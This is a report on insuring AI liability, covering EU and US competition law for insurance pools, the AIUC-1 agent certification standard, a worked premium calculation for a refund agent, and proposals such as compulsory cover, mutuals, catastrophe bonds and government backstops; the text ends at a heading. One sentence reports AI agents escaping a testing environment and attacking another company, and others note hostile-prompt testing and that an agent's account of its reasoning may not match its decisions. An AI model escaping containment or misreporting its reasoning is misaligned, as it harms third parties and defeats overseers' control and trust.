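The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they improve a product or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. Until 31 March 2017, insurers could rely on a block exemption, which automatically treated certain kinds of agreement as meeting these four conditions.

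The exemption covered joint loss statistics and studies. It also covered pools with a market share of up to 20%, or 25% if they included reinsurers. Pools for new risks were exempt for their first three years, whatever their market share. This would have suited an AI pool, which might soon have most of a very small market.

The European Commission's *On the functioning of Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2016) explains why the Commission was inclined to let the exemption end. A study had found only 46 pools that might qualify, and many pools told the Commission that they didn't need the exemption. Brokers had found more competitive ways to combine several insurers' money for one customer. Energy companies complained that the exemption hurt them when they negotiated premiums. Insurers predicted higher prices and fewer pools without it, but most gave no figures.

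Orrick's *European Commission Confirms Insurance Block Exemption Regulation Not to Be Renewed* points out that pools did not become illegal when the exemption lapsed. Insurers now have to judge for themselves whether a pool meets the four conditions, and they bear the risk of being wrong. The nuclear pools offer some encouragement, since in the early 2000s the Commission sent the Swedish, Italian, Spanish and German ones comfort letters, which say informally that it does not intend to act. But the Commission also examines how a pool works. Even if insurers need a pool to cover a risk, its rules are unacceptable if the pool could survive with less restrictive ones.

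### What a regulator could authorise

An AI pool would probably involve several kinds of cooperation, and they carry different legal risks.

| Cooperation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing loss data | ISO has long done this under state regulation | Usually acceptable if the data are aggregated |
| Publishing optional wording | Drafting the wording is not in itself a boycott | Easier to defend if insurers can use their own |
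| Pooling capacity | Exempt if state law regulates it | Defensible if no insurer could cover the risk alone |
| Agreeing to refuse cover | Exempt only if regulated and not a boycott | Hardest to defend, because customers lose a choice |

Even sharing data could be risky in a small market. If only three insurers cover frontier developers, each may learn a good deal about the other two from an average of their claims. In its guidance, the Commission is more cautious about data exchanges in markets with very few competitors.

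The main question for a pool is whether its members may also insure the same risk outside it. If a pool declines to cover AI agents that control power stations but lets members cover them with their own money, it has limited only the risks that members share. If members also promise not to cover those agents separately, the customer may be unable to buy cover at all, and the pool would need a much stronger justification. One justification could be that a member might otherwise take on the same risk twice, which is why nuclear pools have a similar rule. But nuclear pools sell the cover that ordinary policies exclude, whereas a list of AI activities that nobody will insure would leave the customer with no cover.

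American states could authorise most of this. Their regulators already review policy wording and can approve a joint underwriting association to provide cover. Souter, writing for four justices, thought a state could presumably even let insurers fix prices. He did not think it could let them punish competitors that broke the industry's own rules, because Congress gave regulatory power to the states, not groups of insurers. A state could therefore approve an AI pool's exclusions but probably could not protect a boycott of insurers that ignored them.

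In Europe, an agreement among insurers not to cover an activity could still break competition law even if an insurance supervisor approved it. The European Commission could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by publishing guidance on AI pools.

A government in either place could also make the agreement unnecessary by ordering every insurer to exclude an activity, or to hold enough capital to pay for the worst plausible loss. Each insurer would then be following the law rather than a promise to its rivals. The order would also bind insurers outside the pool, whereas Lloyd's could not bind insurers outside its own market with its cyber rule.

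## AI safety standards as conditions of cover

An insurer can make safety a condition of cover only if someone can check whether the policyholder has met it. Safety standards make such checks possible because they list safeguards and tests that an auditor can compare with what a company does. The table shows four ways to write a standard into a policy, with invented terms for an AI agent that refunds online shoppers.

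| Use of the standard | Invented term | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement before cover | The agent must hold a safety certificate | The insurer won't sell a policy |
| Factor in the price | 10% discount for passing a test of how the agent uses payment tools | The company pays the full premium |
| Promise during the policy | The company will repeat the tests every quarter | The insurer may suspend cover |
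| Ground for refusing a claim | No payment if the agent had no cap on refunds | The company bears the loss |

Cyber insurers already use certificates this way. An insurer may dispute a claim if the policyholder misrepresented or let lapse its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Trout and colleagues think this speeds up sales, because an insurer that can refuse such claims has less to check before selling a policy. But a refused claim can leave victims unpaid, so strict conditions may need to be paired with a rule like the one for oil tankers, which lets victims collect from the insurer anyway.

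Safety standards can affect the price of property insurance. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the optional AI exclusions, scores American communities out of 105.5 points for their fire services, emergency communications and water supply. Property owners in communities with better scores pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents. The fire scoring system developed from one published in 1915 and draws on evidence from a century of fires, but nobody has comparable evidence about which AI safeguards deserve the most points.

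### How insurers spread electrical standards

American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was creating a new fire hazard. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. No law required its mark, but insurers came to use it to judge whether a risk was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers looked for it too. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to seek certification.

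Legal requirements came later. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also formed, drafted model codes that require some products to be certified by UL or a similar body. In 1995 UL investigated arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect a dangerous spark in the wiring. It introduced a standard for them in 1996, and the American electrical code required them from 1999.

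Government engineers estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The new requirement probably contributed, but wiring and appliances also changed in other ways during that time.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist expect AI standards to spread for similar reasons. They think AI vendors will need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and will have to adopt insurers' safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout was its consultant at the time, so the prediction also describes the company's business plan. The comparison with UL is weakest where products change after testing. A vendor can alter an AI agent overnight, while a laboratory that tests one toaster can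 expect the next thousand to behave the same way.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents that businesses deploy. The edition of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC attached that edition to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
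|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop agents from exceeding their authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deploying it |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the system does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers give the agent hostile prompts and check whether it produces harmful output, acts outside its purpose, invents facts or misuses its tools. They also test for risks specific to the customer.

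Some safeguards that could limit a large accident are optional, including flagging high-risk output for human review and giving people a way to intervene while the agent is working. Human approval of sensitive actions is also only a supplementary control, so an insurer worried about very large losses would have to ask for it separately.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself, and auditors it has accredited examine the company's other evidence. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. The American compliance firm Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). The British standards body BSI also carries out audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs.

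Certification takes most companies about four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. It begins with choosing which agents to assess and looking for gaps in their safeguards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's staff then help the company fix those gaps before AIUC tests the agent and the auditor does the full audit. This help probably makes some agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests safeguards it helped design.

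AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The table, based on a comparison by Trout and colleagues, shows how the standard differs from three alternatives in how it treats hallucinations, the false statements that AI models generate.

| Standard | Revised | Certificate available | Treatment of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Every few years | Yes | Not mentioned, but companies must define how they check their systems |
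| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Every few years | No | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them |
| STAR for AI | Unknown | Yes | General check for invalid output |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly | Yes | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

According to the comparison, only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on test scores. The paper discloses that AIUC employs three of its authors. AIUC's published list of requirements and controls doesn't give the pass marks, so an insurer would need more information to know how well a certified agent had performed.

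Munich Re and Armilla began with a narrower assessment, for policies that guarantee a model's performance. Suppose a vendor promises that its software will classify 95% of invoices correctly. The assessor tests the software on realistic invoices and estimates the chance that its accuracy will fall below 95%. If accuracy does fall below that level, the insurer pays. Munich Re assesses risks it insures itself, while Armilla evaluates products and arranges cover with other insurers.

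This kind of test measures almost exactly what the policy covers, so the price is easier to justify than one based on a list of 51 requirements. But it gives little information about actions nobody thought to test. Trout and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a smaller part of AI insurance as broader policies grow.

### One agent from application to renewal

Suppose a software company sells an agent that answers customers and issues refunds for 50 online shops. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the recommendations of AIUC and Trout et al.

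The insurer first asks what the agent can do without human approval. The agent reads messages from strangers, sees private order records and moves money. This breaks the "rule of two", a guideline that an agent should have at most two of these powers. With all three, a fraudster who can send the agent instructions might use its access to steal. The company won't give up automatic refunds, so the insurer accepts a cap of $500 per refund and 100 refunds an hour at each shop.

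The insurer also asks who manages the risk, what authority they have and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. Trout and colleagues think these answers may be among the most useful information an insurer can collect.

Next, the auditor checks that the payment system enforces the caps and records every refund, and testers try to trick the agent into paying refunds it shouldn't or revealing someone else's order. They might also feed it false data from another program to see whether it stops the error or spreads it. The company fixes the problems they find, and the testers try again.

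The caps help the insurer choose a limit. If the company takes a day to notice a fault, the agent could pay out at most $500 × 100 × 24, or $1.2 million, at one shop. The same fault at all 50 shops could cost $60 million. AIUC recommends that financial institutions track the same quantities, including the size and speed of transactions, the time needed to contain an error, and how many institutions share a model. The insurer in this example offers a $10 million limit and excludes failures of the underlying model, which another company supplies.

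For the premium, Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

- The agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and the insurer expects one loss per 100,000 conversations. That makes 20 losses a year.
- At an average of $10,000 each, expected losses are $200,000.
- A system factor of 0.8 for good safeguards and a sector factor of 1.25 for online retail leave the figure at $200,000.
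- An accumulation loading of 1.2 raises it to $240,000.
- Dividing by 0.8, to allow for a 20% profit margin, gives a premium of $300,000.

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, which would raise a real premium further.

During the year, the company must keep the caps in place, repeat the tests and tell the insurer before it changes the model. After a loss, the insurer needs records that show whether the excluded model failed or the company configured the agent badly. AIUC-1 requires activity logs, but a full record of every step and protection against tampering are optional. A certified agent's logs might therefore not be enough to settle whether the exclusion applies.

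AIUC advises financial institutions to rely on records of an agent's actions instead of the agent's account of its reasoning, because that account may not match how it reached its decision. The same advice makes sense for insurance claims, where a log of a $500 payment and the permission that allowed it is better evidence than the agent's explanation of why it paid.

At renewal, the insurer can compare its estimate with the year's losses. If there were 30 losses instead of the estimated 20, the same formula would give a premium of $450,000. The company could accept the increase, or require human approval for more refunds and ask for a lower system factor. If it added no safeguards and expected twice as many conversations next year, with losses at the same higher rate, the premium would be $900,000.

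### What is missing for frontier developers

An AIUC-1 certificate for the refund agent would give an insurer little information about the company that trained the underlying model. The standard has no controls for companies that supply models. Its two requirements on catastrophic misuse deal with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence for both is the model developer's own test results. Active monitoring for such misuse is optional.

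Relying on the developer's assessment is reasonable for a small vendor, which can't run its own tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. It would not be enough for an insurer covering the developer, because the insurer would be relying on its own customer to assess the largest risk in the policy. The insurer would want its own specialists to repeat the tests, or at least to examine how the developer ran them.

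It would also want to know how well the developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. An audit of a finished product also doesn't examine how the developer uses models internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a testing environment, so certifying OpenAI's products for customers would not have dealt with that weakness.

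AIUC argues that tests of a model alone can't show that a particular deployment is safe, because the danger also depends on the agent's tools, data and permissions. It recommends a separate layer of disclosures, change notices and shared audits for model suppliers. This upstream layer would matter more for catastrophic liability, but it is the less developed of the two.

### Test scores and later changes

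The premium for the refund agent was based on one loss per 100,000 conversations, but ordinary testing could not confirm that rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, testers would need about 300,000 consecutive conversations without a failure, even if the test conversations closely resembled real ones. Sensiba describes AIUC-1 tests as using thousands of hostile prompts. A clean result from 3,000 realistic conversations would rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000. At that rate, the $300,000 premium would have to be $30 million.

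Hostile prompts also aren't a representative sample of the requests an agent receives. An agent that gives in to 2% of attacks may cause few losses if hardly anyone attacks it. Expensive mistakes may also happen when it serves honest customers, even if it resists every attack. Losses from rare catastrophes are even harder to predict, because a test may not include the combination of circumstances that causes one.

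Trout and colleagues accept that standard benchmarks are crude. They recommend adding tests based on the agent's real work, and attacks designed to show how bad a failure could be. The results can help an insurer compare two applicants, since an agent that fails ten times as often under the same attacks is probably riskier. These results are less useful for setting the absolute price, and least useful for pricing cover that pays only after a very large loss.

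A good score can also go out of date quickly. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the certificate reflects the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results. Even those could be nearly three months old. If a vendor replaced the underlying model the day after a test, customers might use the new version all that time before the next test.

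AIUC-1 requires an accountable manager to approve important changes, such as a new model or a change that moves test performance by 10%. It also requires internal testing of these changes. The company that wants to make the change still makes the first decision. An insurer could require notice of such changes and limit cover until outside testers had checked them.

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be expensive. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the safeguards a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest of the system still works as before. This is practical when the company adds a payment tool, but harder when it switches to a new underlying model, because that might alter the agent's behaviour in almost any task.

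### Who pays the auditor and who sells the cover

Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business and so may examine evidence less closely. Ship classification societies face the same pressure from the owners who pay them. The vendor could also have only its safest agent certified and let customers assume that the certificate covers the others.

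AIUC itself has a larger conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, makes the same argument and adds that the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London. AIUC's incentive to be strict is better than the one credit rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

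Suppose AIUC could earn $50,000 by certifying an AI agent of doubtful safety, and doing so would raise the yearly chance of a $10 million claim from 1% to 3%. Expected claims would rise by $200,000 a year. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it should refuse the certificate. If insurers at Lloyd's bore 95% of the loss, AIUC's expected cost would be $10,000, so it would profit from certifying the agent, at least until those insurers lost confidence in its judgement. If the vendor bought the certificate but no insurance, AIUC would bear none of the loss.

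Other insurers could limit the problem by hiring their own testers and treating AIUC's certificate as one piece of evidence. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". For an insurance pool, this would be a form of accumulation risk, because every policyholder could have the same flaw if a common test missed it.

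Independent accreditation would help too. According to iTeh Standards, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001, including rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest. It doesn't apply to AIUC-1, whose auditors AIUC accredits. The wider market needs similar rules. Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and BSI notes that AI developers provide many of these services. Trout and colleagues report that the national accreditation body has accredited few, if any, of the firms.

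### Audits that public rules could supply

Governments could supply some of the evidence that insurers of frontier developers lack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the models themselves, so Trout and colleagues left it out of their comparison of standards for agents. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to protect the weights of their riskiest models and, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test those models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

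Two California bills addressed who may check AI systems. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Trout and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which governments would license private organisations to test AI products and could revoke the licences of poor testers. A company whose product passed would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. Trout and colleagues warn that lawmakers could lock in a bad standard if they acted too early.

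An insurer normally gains from a strict test because it prevents accidents. If passing the test also defeated victims' claims, the insurer would gain even when the test prevented no accidents, and the victims would bear the losses. Insurers would then have less reason to supervise the testers closely, so the government would have to do it.

Without a special rule, American courts would treat a certificate as only part of the evidence. They usually consider whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For example, a $50,000 safeguard that removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so a company that left it out could be negligent even if it held a certificate. Trout and colleagues think the records from a good audit would still help insurers defend careful companies.

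A law that requires audits can help insurers even if it doesn't mention insurance, because an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't share its audit report. The insurer needs the detailed findings, since a public statement that the developer's access controls were adequate would give it nothing specific to price or write into the policy. If an audit found that 400 employees could copy a model's weights, for example, the insurer could require the developer to cut that number before cover began.

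## Proposals for insuring catastrophic AI liability

Frontier developers can buy a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI risks, far less than the largest claims they might face. OpenAI had secured about $300 million by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He thought they couldn't price a failure in a shared model that led to thousands of claims at once, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

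Several researchers have proposed ways to pay for larger losses. Trout wrote or led four of the main papers, two in 2024 as an independent researcher and two after he joined AIUC, which could profit if governments made insurance compulsory.

### Compulsory insurance for developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure. The model's developer would be strictly liable, and victims could sue no other company. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

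If an AI agent corrupted drug records at 300 hospitals today, patients might sue the hospitals, the software firm that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model. Under Trout's rules they would sue only the developer, so insurers could put all their capacity behind one policy, as they do for a nuclear reactor. But the hospitals and the software firm would have less reason to be careful. Trout accepts that companies using AI can prevent some harm, but cites research that found their role shrinks as models become more autonomous.

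He would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself. He doesn't settle on a figure, but thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. That sum is 400 times the $500 million that Kalinich thought insurers could absorb, so insurance could cover only a small part of it.

In his 2025 paper, Trout contrasts a badly designed insurance requirement with a better one.

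| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Cover required | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the usual catastrophic threats |
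| Captive owned by one developer | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as A from AM Best |

Trout expects that under the broad requirement, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims before working out the right price. Trout also expects that the largest developers would insure themselves.

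Under the narrow requirement, by contrast, too few insurers would want the business. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects supply to fail "much past $500 million". His estimate is informal but close to Kalinich's.

At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Ignoring expenses, the insurer would break even if an accident exhausted the policy every 10 to 17 years. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, so the price of AI cover evidently includes a large charge for uncertainty.

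To fill the gap, Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. He expects the mutual to be cheaper, since it would return surpluses to its members, and to invest more in preventing accidents. The threat would work only if developers believed the government could make insurers take part in the association. A single American state might struggle to do that, because insurers could stop doing business there.

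Compulsory cover also has little effect where developers face little liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that premiums would no longer reflect risk if safe harbours, gaps in the law or weak enforcement protected developers from claims. If Congress barred most lawsuits over AI accidents, for example, a $2 billion policy might be cheap because it would rarely pay out.

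### Developers paying for one another

Trout and colleagues also favour a mutual insurer owned by frontier AI developers. They expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money, which the members would have to provide.

Five members could not do this quickly from premiums alone. Suppose each wants $2 billion of cover and has a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses it all. Expected losses are $100 million a year, or $20 million per member. If premiums matched expected losses, the mutual would need 20 years to collect enough for one claim, but there is about a 22% chance of at least one claim in the first five years. The members would have to put in capital at the start or promise to pay more after an accident. Shipowners' clubs, which Afroze takes as the model for AI pools, rely partly on such promises.

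In a 2025 paper that Trout cites, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes shared residual liability for frontier AI firms. As Trout and colleagues describe the idea, the company that caused the disaster pays first. If the claims would bankrupt it, the rest of the industry pays the remainder. The responsible company's shareholders could lose everything, so they have more reason to prevent accidents than they would under a mutual that pays from the first dollar. Other developers would have a reason to watch the company, but they would need some right to inspect its systems.

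Both arrangements depend on developers having money after an AI catastrophe, when they might have much less. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause share prices to fall sharply and make credit harder to obtain. A developer might then owe its competitor's victims billions of dollars just as investors stopped funding it. The levy on American reactor owners carries less of this risk, because people keep buying electricity after a nuclear accident.

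*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance would cover the largest losses. Such a pool could collect useful claims data, but it would leave the government with most of the risk that a catastrophe pool is supposed to share.

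### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors buy catastrophe bonds, with a separate company holding their money in safe assets. The developer pays them interest each year. If an AI catastrophe specified in the bond happens, some or all of the money goes towards the claims and the investors lose it. If none happens before the bond ends, they get their money back. Because the money is set aside in advance, its payment doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay.

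AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. It adds four to six times that amount as their reward for taking an uncertain risk:

Yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

Five developers paying $10 million each would provide $50 million a year, enough for about $350 million to $500 million of cover. This range depends heavily on the 2% estimate, which is not based on a loss record. If investors thought 4% more realistic and wanted the same multiples, the cost would be 20% to 28%, and $50 million would buy only about $180 million to $250 million.

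According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, since Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. An AI accident would also probably reduce the value of technology shares, which many investors already own, whereas a hurricane usually wouldn't. AI Frontiers suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but that would add to their costs.

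Defining the event that makes the bond pay is also hard. A court judgment is accurate but may take years, and a faster measurable event may not match the loss. If a bond paid whenever a model was offline for 48 hours, a harmless three-day outage would trigger it, while a month of undetected payroll errors would not. The bond could also pay once AI losses across the whole industry passed a set level, though this would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent its own accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) names the lack of an accepted trigger as the reason nobody has issued such bonds.

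To reward safety, the AI Frontiers proposal would charge riskier developers more, based on an independent index of their safeguards. Someone would first have to build an index that predicts large losses, which the bond market would not do by itself. As Trout and colleagues point out, investors know much less about a developer's systems than the developer does, so they would still need standards, tests and audits.

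### Charging for harm that nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors on the 2026 paper, wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. When a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation the developer owes.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) combines strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system causes $5 million of damage to a power grid, and a court finds that the same failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The court could add the expected harm, $200 million, in punitive damages. If courts did this after every such near miss, developers would in effect pay in instalments for a disaster that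 they could never pay for afterwards.

Trout (2024) raises several objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, accidents that reveal larger risks might be hard to find, and juries' estimates would vary widely. Developers might also get better value from lawyers than from safety work. In the power grid example, a lawyer who persuaded the court that the chance was 1 in 10,000 would save the developer $180 million. Some American states forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, so a pool could not always cover them.

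Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on the risk, estimated from a regular survey of experts. Developers would have to take part in the survey.

The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above 1%, but the group expected only 15% to, the 30% would earn a reward. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Because developers would gain from a low estimate, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

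The method could reveal what experts believe, but those beliefs might be badly wrong about an unprecedented disaster. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. An advantage of the fee over insurance is that the government could collect it even for the risk of a disaster that would leave no one able to pay or claim. In that case, the fee would work as a tax on dangerous activity.

He would spend some of the revenue on safety research, and give more to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula he borrows, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. Developers might try to exploit this by agreeing to support one another's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

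### State guarantees and terrorism insurance

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $150 billion, of which Trout and colleagues attribute only $14 billion to loss of life and $42 billion to loss of property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, but they think the withdrawal of insurance made it worse. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, which borrowers suddenly could not buy.

Congress created a federal programme in 2002 to bring insurers back to terrorism cover. As AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains, certain insurers must offer this cover to businesses. Under the current rules, after a large attack each insurer pays its losses up to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of losses above that, and the insurer pays the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and a $700 million loss would pay $300 million,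 and the government would pay $400 million. The programme stops paying once total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

Insurers don't pay for this guarantee in advance. If total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on businesses' insurance premiums. For larger losses, taxpayers may bear more of the cost.

After IRA bombings in London, Britain's insurers and government instead set up Pool Re in 1993, a mutual that reinsures terrorism risk. Insurers keep part of each loss and pay Pool Re to take the rest. If Pool Re's fund runs out, the Treasury lends it money, which it must repay from later income. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee in ordinary years, so premiums include some of the guarantee's cost before an attack happens.

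A free guarantee can encourage insurers to take too much risk. For example, an insurer might cover many tall buildings in one district because the government would pay most of the loss from an attack. Trout and colleagues call the American programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A fee reduces this problem only if it rises with the risk. Trout notes that the fees for federal nuclear indemnity depended on a reactor's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

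The American programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. At earlier renewals, insurers and property owners argued that private cover would shrink without the programme, while critics argued that it held back private reinsurance and gave insurers a free benefit. Congress let it lapse briefly at the start of 2015, then renewed it. Charging insurers in advance, as Britain does, would address some of the critics' objections while keeping the guarantee.

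An ordinary AI accident would not qualify, because the programme covers only attacks that the government certifies as terrorism. Congress also couldn't simply apply the programme's formula to AI. Suppose a developers' mutual collected $100 million a year in premiums and owed a $2 billion claim. It would pay the first $20 million, a fifth of its premiums, and then $396 million of the remainder. The government would pay almost $1.6 billion. A specialised AI insurer would need to bear a fixed amount of the loss itself, large enough to do it serious financial damage.

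CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes in stages, after the government has begun collecting better data on incidents. It argues that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private insurance develops as optimists expect. That understates the cost, because developers and insurers could take more risk as soon as they knew the government would pay. Trout and colleagues would instead attach conditions to the government's cover, such as security requirements or premiums. They also suggest that governments could give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models.

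### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who pays | For which events | Up to what sum | Who sets the safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped strict liability (Trout, 2024) | The developer and its insurers | Critical AI Occurrences | A cap above the developer's means | Mainly insurers |
| Narrow requirement (Trout, 2025) | A mutual or joint underwriting association | Named catastrophes | About $2 billion per developer | The mutual or association |
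| Three layers (Stetler) | Insurers, an industry pool, then the government | Losses of every size | Federal reinsurance for the largest losses | Rules on who is eligible for cover |
| Residual liability (Friedman) | Other developers | Disasters that would bankrupt one developer | Whatever it can't pay | Developers watching one another |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Investors | Events that meet the trigger | $350 million to $500 million at first | An independent safety index |
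| Punitive damages (Weil) | The developer | Smaller accidents that reveal uninsurable risks | The expected uninsurable harm | Courts, indirectly |
| Risk-based fee (Trout, 2024) | Developers in advance, the government afterwards | Disasters named in the survey | Losses that private insurers can't cover | The government, through its survey questions |
| Staged backstop (CSIS) | The government, above private cover | Catastrophic, correlated losses | Losses beyond private capacity | Licensed verification organisations |

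### A $20 billion loss under two designs

Suppose a flaw in one developer's model lets criminals alter payments at thousands of companies, and courts uphold $20 billion of claims against the developer. The table compares Trout's narrow requirement with a tower of the layers that Trout and colleagues survey. In the tower, whose layer sizes are invented, the government pays everything above $5 billion. The narrow requirement appears twice, for a developer that can pay $8 billion from its own funds and for one that can pay $100 billion.

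| Source of money | Narrow requirement, $8 billion developer | Narrow requirement, $100 billion developer | Tower with a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory policy | $2 billion | $2 billion | None |
| Private insurers | None | None | $0.5 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | None | None | $0.5 billion |
| Developers' mutual | None | None | $4 billion |
| The developer's own funds | $8 billion | $18 billion | None |
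| Government | None | None | $15 billion |
| Victims left unpaid | $10 billion | None | None |

Under the narrow requirement, the poorer developer's victims receive half of what they are owed. Under shared residual liability, other developers would pay the missing $10 billion, or $2.5 billion each if there were four. The richer developer can pay all its victims, so the main purpose of its policy is to make an outside insurer inspect its systems.

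The tower pays every victim, but it also relieves a rich developer of most of its liability. If the mutual has five equal members, the developer pays $800 million towards the mutual's layer and avoids the $18 billion it would otherwise owe, while taxpayers pay $15 billion. The government could prevent this by paying victims first and then claiming the money from the developer. It could recover the full $15 billion from the richer developer, and perhaps half of it from the poorer one.

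The tower may also have gaps. If the altered payments did not meet the bonds' trigger, investors would keep their $500 million and somebody else would have to cover that part of the loss. If the responsible developer went bankrupt before paying its share of the mutual's layer, the other four members would owe $1 billion each.

### Setting a price without a record of losses

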